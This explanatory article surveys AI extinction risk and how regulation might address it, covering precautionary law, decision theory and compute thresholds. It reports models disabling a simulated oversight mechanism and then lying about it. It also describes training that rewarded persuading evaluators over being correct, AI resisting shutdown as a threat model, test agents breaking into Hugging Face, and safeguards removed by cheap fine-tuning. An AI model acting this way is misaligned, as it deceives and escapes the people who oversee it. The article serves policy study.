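# Regulating AI against extinction risk: precautionary rules, ethical guidelines and binding law

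## Extinction risk from AI and the rules proposed against it

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. The wider term existential risk also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future. Legislators became interested after 2022, when companies started to sell general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, which write text and code, answer scientific questions and increasingly act on their own. Some researchers, executives and officials want rules on how companies build and use the most capable of these systems, which the industry calls frontier models. Others think the danger is speculative and the proposed rules are costly.

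### The argument in outline

The worry that AI could cause human extinction dates from the early years of computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The current argument has four steps: AI systems become more capable than people, their goals are not reliably the ones their makers intended, they can resist correction, and the resulting error may be irreversible.

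The main reason to expect systems that outperform people, and to expect them soon, is that companies now use AI to build AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, describes how this could speed up AI research. Once AI does research at the level of human experts, the computing power that a single leading developer already has could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, where the companies now employ thousands. These AI researchers would build better successors, which would do the next round of research faster.

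Whether such a loop speeds up or dies out depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is below 1, new ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that at such values the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if nothing else limited it. On the little data available, this acceleration could not happen if experiments need computing power that grows in proportion to the size of training runs, and nobody yet knows whether they do. The extinction argument does not depend on a sudden jump, because systems that overtook people over several decades would raise the same problem, though with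 more time to notice it.

Developers do not write goals into an AI model. Training adjusts the model until its outputs score well, and developers cannot fully predict the behaviour that results. Sometimes the score is a poor measure of what the developer wants. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but did not make the answers right more often. A model can also learn the wrong goal when the score is sound. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals conflict with what its makers, its users or society intend. Misalignment is harmless in the coin-collecting agent, but the fear is that it would cause harm in a system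 more capable than its makers.

A capable enough AI system has a reason to hide its errors and avoid shutdown, because it will not reach its current goal if people switch it off or retrain it. This makes it hard to correct, whatever its goal, even if it has no malice or survival instinct. Researchers have produced crude versions of this behaviour in the laboratory. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Because the experimenters provoked this behaviour, the results are weak evidence of how often it would arise unprompted. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI at the time lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control, above all the ability to carry out long plans. That judgement now has to be weighed against incidents such as the July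 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's own test agents.

The error would be final if people could no longer reach the system. Chan and colleagues describe AI that keeps running outside its operators' computers, in networks that are hard to contain. At the extreme, the outcomes include the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Experts disagree on whether "loss of control" has to be permanent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that this wording leaves room for recovery, whereas Bengio and colleagues count only cases with no clear way to regain control. Under either definition people can no longer correct, contain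 or shut down the system, but extinction would require loss of control in the stricter sense.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI with dangerous abilities and bad goals also needs an environment in which it can do harm, and people control that environment directly. An AI with internet access, permission to run code or move money, and a role in running a power grid has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Some sceptics think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

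Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen. Loss of control remains a danger even if every developer and user means well, so it calls for different remedies. Refusing requests for weapon instructions stops some malicious customers, but it does nothing about a system that misbehaves inside the company that trained it, before its release. The two risks can overlap, since someone could instruct an AI to undermine human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also argues that disruption by AI could make people lose control of things they depend on, such as a reliable supply of food, without any AI system gaining control itself.

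### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

The best-known public endorsement of the concern is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that mitigating the "risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives of the three leading AI companies of the time: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted the conspicuous absence of Meta's leaders.

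The sentence contains no probability, mechanism or proposed measure, which helps explain why the heads of rival companies could all sign it. It is evidence only that many well-informed people take the danger seriously. Its effect was political, and four months later Oliver Dowden, then the United Kingdom's deputy prime minister, repeated it to the United Nations General Assembly (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Five of the signatories (Hinton, Bengio, Andrew Barto, Eric Horvitz and Dawn Song) also co-wrote the 2026 paper on automated AI research, which does propose measures.

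### Kinds of rule

Product safety regulation usually works by trial and error. When a car or drug injures people, regulators recall it, courts award the victims compensation, and lawmakers improve the rules. Nobody would be left to do this after human extinction, so a rule to prevent it has to work the first time, and lawmakers have to adopt it before they have the evidence they would normally wait for.

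Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Proposals for resolving it differ in what they regulate, when they apply and who can enforce them.

A rule on development governs which AI models a company may train, under what conditions and how fast. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider allowing continued development only if safety measures are adequate, and confining some automated research to computers cut off from the internet. They also suggest a cap on how far capabilities may rise within a given period, which *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of their paper by the research institute GovAI, calls a "speed limit". A rule on use governs what people do with a finished system. One example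 is the European Union's ban on social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or status. Developers run new models inside their own companies before selling them, so a rule that applies only from the moment of sale does not cover the period in which a loss of control could begin.

Ex ante rules, which include licences and compulsory tests, apply before any harm occurs, while ex post rules apply afterwards, mainly through liability. Michael Frank gives an example of liability in *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, published in 2023 by the Washington think tank CSIS. He argues that if an algorithm hacks into a computer, either its developer or the person instructing it would be liable under the existing Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and judges can decide which. The prospect of damages may make a company careful in advance. But no company will pay damages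 for an extinction, so liability can help prevent one only indirectly, by punishing earlier, smaller failures.

Enforcement ranges from none to fines and court orders. Ethical guidelines are published principles with no legal penalty, such as those adopted in 2019 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. A voluntary commitment is a company's more specific promise about its own conduct, and no authority can enforce it as such. Most of the promises that bear on extinction risk are in frontier safety frameworks, where developers state which dangerous abilities would trigger which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Binding law consists of rules that a court or regulator can enforce. At the end of 2025, most management of AI risk was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn company practices into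 legal duties.

A measure is precautionary if it guards against serious or irreversible harm without waiting for full scientific certainty. A company can adopt such a measure voluntarily, and many laws require little. Debates about AI often confuse caution with enforcement, as if a precautionary measure had to be a law and a law had to be strict.

| | Voluntary | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| **More cautious** | Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons | California's bill SB 1047 (2024), which aimed at catastrophic harm from models that did not yet exist; the governor vetoed it |
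| **Less cautious** | The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which recommends ways to organise accountability | The European Union's requirement that generative AI disclose that it is not human |

The developers in the upper left acted without proof of danger or a legal order, and they could still reverse the decision. A company that breaks the disclosure rule in the lower right faces a penalty, but the rule does not limit what the company may train.

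### The positions and how they developed

The dispute has four main positions. Supporters of precautionary rules want governments to require safeguards, tests or a slower pace before anyone has proved the danger. Supporters of prohibition want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks, until its makers can show that it is safe. A third group favours ethical guidelines and voluntary commitments, which companies can adopt and revise faster than a parliament can pass a law. Opponents of precaution would rely on existing law, sector-specific rules and the courts, so that society does not give up the benefits of AI to avoid an unproven harm.

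People who believe in the danger can differ on which of these positions they hold. Frank wants regulation to protect innovation and thinks the courts can fill gaps in the law, but also writes that even a small existential risk deserves attention. Frank's comparison is with the $150 million a year that NASA has spent on finding and tracking large asteroids. The positions also overlap, because some concern how cautious to be and others concern which instrument to use. For example, a supporter of precaution may welcome company promises as a stopgap.

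The main events run as follows:

- January 2017: researchers meeting at Asilomar in California draw up 23 principles for AI, an early set of ethical guidelines.
- May 2019: the OECD adopts its AI principles.
- March 2023: an open letter calls for a six-month pause in the development of the most advanced AI. No pause follows.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes the Statement on AI Risk.
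- October 2023: President Biden issues an executive order on AI standards, which the Trump administration later revokes.
- November 2023: governments hold the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Further summits follow in Seoul (May 2024) and Paris (February 2025).
- August 2024: the European Union's AI Act enters into force. It grades obligations by risk and, as Druzin and colleagues complain, does not directly confront extinction.
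- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- July 2025: the European Commission publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a law on transparency in frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act follows in December.
- September 2026: Chan and colleagues urge governments to prepare ways to slow and constrain automated AI research.
- November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress in the US midterm elections, as Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* counts two architects of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, among the new members of the House. The AI issue that Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, puts at the centre of key races is opposition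 to data centres, a grievance quite separate from extinction.

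## Why proponents of precaution would act before the danger is proved

Proponents of precaution fear that the first conclusive proof that AI can cause extinction would be the extinction itself. Small island states made a similar argument in the 1991 climate negotiations, when the science of global warming was less settled. As Druzin and colleagues recall, Vanuatu's ambassador Robert van Lierop told the other delegations that his side could not wait for certainty: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." He was defending the precautionary principle, which began in environmental law.

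### From German law to Rio and Wingspread

The term "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly the principle of taking care in advance. West Germany wrote the principle into its environmental law in the 1970s, mainly in air pollution rules that made factories limit even emissions that nobody had shown to be harmful. In the 1980s governments began to put it into international agreements, including the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

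The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, scientific uncertainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. In January 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stricter version. The Wingspread Statement covers human health as well as the environment, omits the reference to cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

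These two texts are the usual examples of a weak and a strong version of the precautionary principle. Under the weak version, a government may reject a measure because it is too expensive or unlikely to work, but not merely because the science is incomplete. Under the strong version, the developer has to prove that a product is safe before going ahead. Applied to AI, the weak version would let a government demand tests of a frontier model without first showing that the model is dangerous. The strong version would stop the company from training the model until it had shown that the model was safe. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a highly capable model is safe, so this would amount to a ban for some time.

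One argument for shifting the burden of proof is that the party creating a danger usually knows most about it. Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice made this argument in a 1995 dissent on French nuclear tests, and Druzin and colleagues extend it to AI companies. The argument only partly fits AI. Developers know more about their models than any regulator does and can run more tests, but even they cannot fully predict what the models will do.

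*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes the division into weak and strong precaution, using the example of navigators, whose precautions differ in kind and can't be ranked by strength. For regulation, it is more useful to ask who has to show what, and what happens if they fail.

### Does international law already oblige states to regulate AI?

Druzin and colleagues think that international law obliges states to act before the danger is proved. They argue that precaution is a general principle of that law and now extends beyond the environment to any existential risk. They also cite the right to life in human rights treaties, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. If courts read that right in a precautionary way, a state that hosts AI developers would have to regulate them, even though the danger is unproven and human rights law does not bind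 the companies directly. The duty would also cover harm that crosses borders.

Many environmental treaties contain the precautionary principle. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted a trend towards treating it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The chamber also held that a state fails in its duty of care if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks". The European Union's treaties mention precaution only in connection with the environment, but its courts have also applied the principle to medicines and consumer safety.

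But the article's own footnotes contain much of the case against its argument. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The WTO's appeal body had earlier found the principle's status outside environmental law especially unclear. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst reads the principle as a strict duty to act, but confines it to the environment.

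In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states owe each other on climate change, which was a chance to settle whether precaution is a binding duty in that field. The published opinion places the duties to prevent significant environmental harm and to cooperate under customary law. It lists precaution later, under "Other principles", along with equity and sustainable development. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a summary by a network of environmental lawyers, describes precaution as a guiding principle for interpretation. UNRIC's *Climate*, from a United Nations information office, goes further and reports that the principle "applies in full", but the structure of the opinion supports the narrower reading. A guiding principle helps a court decide how far an existing duty reaches. It does not create a new duty, and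 certainly not one about AI, which the judges were not discussing.

The strong version has even less support. In a 2010 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the same court declined to reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues concede that a general reversal does not have enough international support.

Their argument from the right to life has a firmer legal basis. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interprets that right as covering "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has found that states must protect people from natural disasters and must license and supervise dangerous activities such as waste sites and reservoirs. But the hazards in those cases were of a familiar kind, and only their timing or extent was uncertain. Druzin and colleagues place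 extinction by AI among the risks whose very existence scientists dispute. When the Committee explicitly endorses precaution, it is discussing environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development.

They also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered harm from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead. The outcome counts against them. The majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders, and a government could say the same about AI while the danger is still years away.

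Enforcement would be difficult in the two countries that matter most. The United States ratified the Covenant but declared that its courts could not apply the relevant articles directly, and China has signed it without ratifying. Even if a court accepted the argument, each state could still choose how to comply. The article does not specify which rules a state would have to adopt, so a modest system of risk assessment might be enough.

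International law supports a government that wants to act more than a litigant who wants to force a government to act. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a scientific opinion that only a respected minority holds. A state that restricted dangerous AI products could cite that ruling in its defence if a trading partner complained. Whether such restrictions would be wise is a question for decision theory.

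### When to plan for the worst case

Regulators normally weigh a danger by multiplying its size by its probability. The economist Frank Knight pointed out in 1921 that people can sometimes list the possible outcomes but can't assign a probability to any of them, which is now called Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, thinks AI may be such a case. He sees no basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent.

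Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, is one of the best-known critics of the precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that the principle in its strong form threatens to paralyse the people who use it. But he made an exception, the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. For irreversible harm, he has separately borrowed the idea of an option from finance, arguing that it is worth giving something up to keep a choice open while more information comes in. Delaying an AI system keeps open the choice to release it later, whereas nobody could undo a release that ended in extinction.

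The decision rule that fits the exception is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. One gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is the better choice.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, would be absurd in everyday life because it would rule out crossing a road. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet three conditions taken from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and finds the worst outcome of the risky option unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be "realistic", so that only credible threats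 count.

Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome, and one can at least argue that reliable probabilities are lacking. The condition that people care little about the gains they would give up is harder to meet, because Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Gardiner faced the same problem with climate change and answered that the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable compared with the damage it might prevent. A proponent of pacing can similarly argue that a slower schedule postpones the benefits of AI without cancelling them, though the losses from the delay then have to be small enough.

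Past uses of the rule give reason to apply it carefully. Gardiner applied it to genetically modified crops and the political theorist Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power, and Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that society may sometimes take too many such measures.

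### A worked example

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to let a company proceed with a powerful AI system. The figures below are invented and represent the total value to society.

| | AI is benign | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Proceed** | 100 | −10,000 |
| **Restrict** | 60 | 60 |

Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous. The expected value of proceeding is 100(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p*, or 100 − 10,100*p*. Restricting is worth 60 either way. The two are equal when *p* is 40/10,100, or about 0.4 percent. A regulator who maximises expected value therefore restricts the system if *p* is higher. A regulator who follows maximin compares the worst outcome of each choice, −10,000 for proceeding and 60 for restricting, and restricts the system at any probability above zero.

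The rules disagree most when the danger is very unlikely. At a probability of one in a million, proceeding has an expected value of 99.99, and a regulator following maximin would give up nearly 40 units of that. Economists objected to Rawls that only an infinitely risk-averse person would choose this way. Sunstein replies that the objection assumes a known probability, whereas maximin is meant for cases where nobody knows the probability. A regulator who knows the chance is one in a million has no reason to use maximin.

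The table also shows why Gardiner needs the condition about gains. If a benign system were worth 5,000 instead of 100, a regulator using expected value would let the company proceed unless the probability of the danger was above about 33 percent. Maximin would still require a restriction, because it considers only the worst case. Giving up 40 to avoid a possible loss of 10,000 may be sensible even without knowing the odds, but giving up 4,940 is much harder to justify.

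### Catastrophe on both sides

In the first table, restriction carries no risk, but real restrictions usually do. If a country holds back its own developers, a less careful rival may build the dangerous system first. The country may also face a pandemic without the drugs that AI would have designed. The next example, which also uses invented figures, therefore assumes that restriction can lead to catastrophe too.

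| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Proceed** | 100 | −10,000 |
| **Restrict** | 60 | −10,000 |

The worst cases are now equally bad, so maximin gives no guidance. Comparing the next-worst outcomes, a common way to break the tie, would favour proceeding here, even if proceeding made catastrophe far more likely.

This illustrates with numbers Sunstein's old objection that precaution leads to paralysis. If every option carries a risk of disaster, a principle that forbids such risks forbids every option, including doing nothing. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, thinks that policymakers nearly always face the situation in the second table. For example, no policy can rule out a terrible pandemic, so an official looking for an option that excludes the worst case will not find one.

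The regulator can still compare the options by expected value. If restriction leads to catastrophe with probability *q*, its expected value is 60 − 10,060*q*, and it is the better choice when *p* exceeds *q* by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If *q* is 1 percent, *p* has to be above roughly 1.4 percent. The regulator therefore needs to know how much the restriction reduces the chance of catastrophe, which maximin leaves out.

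The philosopher Daniel Steel has tried to repair the principle by requiring proportionality, which consists of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not forbid a measure that it justifies. A regulator who restricts AI because credible experts warn of extinction must therefore give equal weight to any equally credible warning that the restriction itself would cause extinction. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the measures that pass the consistency test.

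Steel's repair works when the evidence is much stronger on one side. If the warnings about AI rest on experiments and those about restriction are made up, the regulator can set a standard of evidence that admits the first and excludes the second, which returns the table to its original form. The repair helps less when both dangers are credible, and the danger that a rival will race ahead is credible. Someone then has to judge, however roughly, which catastrophe is more likely. The design of the measure also matters, because a restriction that binds the rival too would remove much of the danger of restricting.

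### Conflicts with other rules of rational choice

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precaution, when stated precisely, contradicts principles that any rational chooser should accept. Stewart (2024) presents and extends this argument in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

Peterson's first version of the precautionary principle has two clauses. The first requires choosing the act less likely to have a fatal outcome. The second counts two acts as equally good if they are equally likely to have one. This gives the wrong answer if, for example, two ways of restricting AI each have a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, but differ in their other possible results. Suppose the first has a 59 percent chance of a result worth 60 and a 40 percent chance of a result worth 20, while the second has a 40 percent chance of the result worth 60 and a 59 percent chance of the result worth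 20. The first is plainly better, since the danger is the same and the better result is more likely, yet the principle counts them as equally good.

A proponent can drop the second clause and let ordinary considerations decide between equally dangerous acts. Peterson has another version without that clause, but it faces a different problem. Most theories of rational choice hold that a large enough gain can justify a small enough increase in the chance of disaster. Suppose that accepting one extra chance in a billion of losing 10,000 would raise the ordinary result from 60 to 100. Nearly everyone would accept, but a regulator who always puts the chance of disaster first has to refuse.

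Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in 2017 that Peterson's proofs assume too much. They require a chooser who can rank every act against every other, and precaution matters most to people who cannot do this. Such people may be unable to tell which of two outcomes is more likely, or to weigh lives saved against freedoms lost. Stewart shows that the contradictions remain without those assumptions. His version allows for events whose likelihoods cannot be compared and options that cannot be ranked. He assumes little more than that the chooser finds at least one option acceptable in any set. Boyer-Kassem also objected that in the most important cases people cannot even define the outcomes properly. Stewart answers that the outcomes may be provisional or vague, but that the principle cannot be applied without some description of them.

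The theorems are a serious problem for anyone who wants precaution to rank every option by its chance of disaster. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is more modest and only removes one excuse for inaction. *The precautionary principle*, an article on public decision-making, defends a similarly modest reading, in which precaution helps officials set up a decision without challenging the standard rules for making it. On this reading, officials should compare an act with its feasible alternatives and include outcomes that science has not confirmed. The regulator in the worked example, however, still needs another way to choose between the rows.

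### Very small probabilities

Extinction would be so large a loss that even a tiny chance of it can outweigh everything else. Phillips-Robins cites an example from the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. Some scientists had suggested that a particle accelerator might create a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that would collapse the Earth into a very dense sphere. Posner estimated that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected cost of at least $600 million. By this reasoning, anyone who can imagine a bad enough disaster has an argument for stopping any experiment. In the first table, raising the loss from 10,000 to 1,000,000 would lower the threshold for restriction from 0.4 percent to 0.004 percent.

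The natural defence is Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic, which lets a regulator dismiss the strangelet and keep the threats that informed people find credible. Phillips-Robins objects that nobody can sort threats this way without using probabilities. The cut-off would also vary. For example, a 0.01 percent risk of an accident at a nuclear plant may be tolerable when a 0.001 percent risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. An official who has the numbers to set these cut-offs might as well use them for the whole decision. Sunstein notices the same problem in Gardiner's account, since calling an outcome unrealistic is already a judgment about its probability.

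Applying a threshold requires some idea of the probability, but a less precise one than the objection implies. In the first table, the regulator has to know only whether the probability is above or below 0.4 percent. If all the credible estimates ran from 1 to 30 percent, it would be clear that the system should wait, even if nobody knew which estimate was right. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis. His example is a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, which is worth adopting wherever in that range the benefits fall. The method fails if the estimates run from 0.01 to 10 percent, because the threshold then lies inside the range.

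Tiny probabilities are also a problem for opponents of precaution. For anyone who multiplies probabilities by losses, even a tiny chance of extinction dominates the calculation, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Phillips-Robins suggests that officials should trust a claim less as it becomes more extravagant. An estimate that a policy will save ten lives may well be right, but an estimate that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the evaluation. This approach is sensible in most fields, but it counts against true warnings of extinction as much as false ones, so it cannot replace examining the evidence for the particular danger.

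### Cost-benefit analysis as an alternative

Phillips-Robins wants United States agencies to apply quantified cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic and existential risks, as they do to other regulations. The proposal would amend Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to assessing new rules. An agency would estimate how likely a catastrophe is, how much harm it would do and how far a rule would reduce the danger. It would normally adopt the rule only if the benefits exceeded the costs. The Rio wording is less demanding because it refers only to cost-effective measures. A government can identify such a measure by fixing its goal and looking for the cheapest way to reach it, without having to show that the goal is worth the money.

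Phillips-Robins's proposal is meant to make agencies pay more attention to the risk of extinction, which they tend to ignore. The Supreme Court has in some circumstances let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. Phillips-Robins would also have agencies report every year on the catastrophic and existential risks in their field, with expert estimates of probability and proposals for reducing the risks.

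The main argument is that officials cannot avoid probabilities. Whether an official stops the company in the first table or lets it proceed, the decision implies a judgment about whether the danger is more or less likely than 0.4 percent. It is better to state the probability, so that others can criticise and improve it. Precaution also gives an agency no way to decide how much to spend or which of several incompatible measures to choose. Phillips-Robins thinks it amounts to little more than "Do something!"

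Sunstein is unconvinced that a choice reveals a meaningful probability. An economist could work out the probabilities implied by how his two Labradors respond to cars, strangers and mysterious noises, but nobody would base a regulation on them. The disagreement is over whether a number with little evidence behind it is better than none. Phillips-Robins has a good answer to the charge that such estimates reflect human bias: fear and habit distort an intuitive preference for caution just as much, and a written estimate is easier to correct. But a precise figure can give an agency more confidence than its evidence justifies, so this method depends heavily on how well anyone can estimate the probability of extinction from AI.

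Phillips-Robins admits that the method has trouble with extreme outcomes, using climate change as an example. Scientists estimate about a 5 percent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than five degrees. If the possible values follow a bell curve, warming of more than six degrees is very unlikely. If extreme values are more common than the bell curve allows, which statisticians call a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees could exceed 1 percent. The data do not show which is right. The economist Martin Weitzman proved that with a fat enough tail, and under standard assumptions about how people value consumption, the expected loss becomes infinite, which would imply that society should spend almost all its income on prevention. Analysts can avoid this absurd result by setting a maximum loss, such as a value for human extinction, but the answer then depends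 heavily on the value they pick.

For this reason, Phillips-Robins would treat the totals as guidance and require agencies to explain in words why a measure makes sense. This procedure would not necessarily be lenient towards developers. In the first table, a regulator who put the danger at 1 percent would value proceeding at −1 and restricting at 60, and so would restrict the system without appealing to precaution.

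## Precautionary rules for building and releasing advanced AI

Proponents of precaution want regulators to act before anyone has proved the danger. They want rules on how companies build models as well as on how people use them, because a model can do harm inside the laboratory and nobody can recall it once its maker has published it.

### Why regulate development as well as use

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) counts the models companies use for their own programming and research among the least governed AI systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), acknowledges early signs that AI is speeding up AI development. If that continues, the riskiest use of a model may be inside the company that made it.

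Training can also go wrong without anyone noticing. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin describe a training run at OpenAI in which a programming error reversed the sign of the score. The model learned to write what human raters liked least. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. The model produced only obscene text, but a rule on how AI is used would not have covered the mistake, which happened during training.

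A release is hard to reverse if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model. The weights of Meta's Llama 2 take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on most modern smartphones, and Meta cannot switch off the copies. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 on extra training to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost about $5 million to train. The altered model then gave advice on recreating a pandemic virus, which the original had refused to give. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can still withdraw the model unless someone steals a copy, so irreversibility is a weaker argument for precaution in that case.

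Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should regulate AI as a technology, instead of one application at a time. They argue that many risks exist wherever a capable system runs, that separate laws for each use would leave gaps, and that developers cannot control what others do with a general-purpose system. They want regulators to examine a system's design, objectives, training and testing, and to approve it before development and again before deployment. They rely on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They answer the objection that this rule gives up enormous gains by arguing that human life is already very valuable and that people will go on innovating without extremely capable AI.

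Their argument is strongest for powerful, autonomous systems and weaker for some of their other examples, such as discrimination, where courts can compensate the victims and order a company to change its methods. Taken literally, their suggested licence for "applying an AI in a new context" would cover a vast number of ordinary products. Later proposals mostly cover only a few developers and a few catastrophic risks.

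Opponents of rules on AI development say that regulating use instead leaves developers free to experiment. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) replies that rules on use can be just as onerous as rules on development, and often more so. A bank or hospital that buys a model may have to do compliance work that the developer could have done once for all customers.

### Registration above a compute threshold

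Suppose a company plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A registration rule requires the company to tell the government about the training run if the run uses more than a set amount of compute, but does not yet require it to prove that the model is safe.

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

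compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, with about two to process the token and about four to adjust the model afterwards. Training this model therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP), which exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ that Anthropic has proposed for a federal law. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would need 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the threshold.

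The regulator can check the company's figure against its hardware. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the larger run takes about 104 days on 10,000 chips. A company would struggle to hide that many chips, or their electricity use, for that long. Some campaigners therefore want to control the hardware itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global "pause button" that stops dangerous training runs by restricting access to compute.

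Compute is a useful measure because a regulator can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But the danger depends on what the model can do, which compute does not measure. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after two years a company could match the 400-billion-parameter model with 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations and would not have to register. Very little extra compute can also make an existing model much more dangerous, as the $200 experiment shows.

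A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic analysis of proposals to slow AI, Gan (2026) notes that the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, a company whose models now use a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about 20 months, even if its models were by then far behind the frontier.

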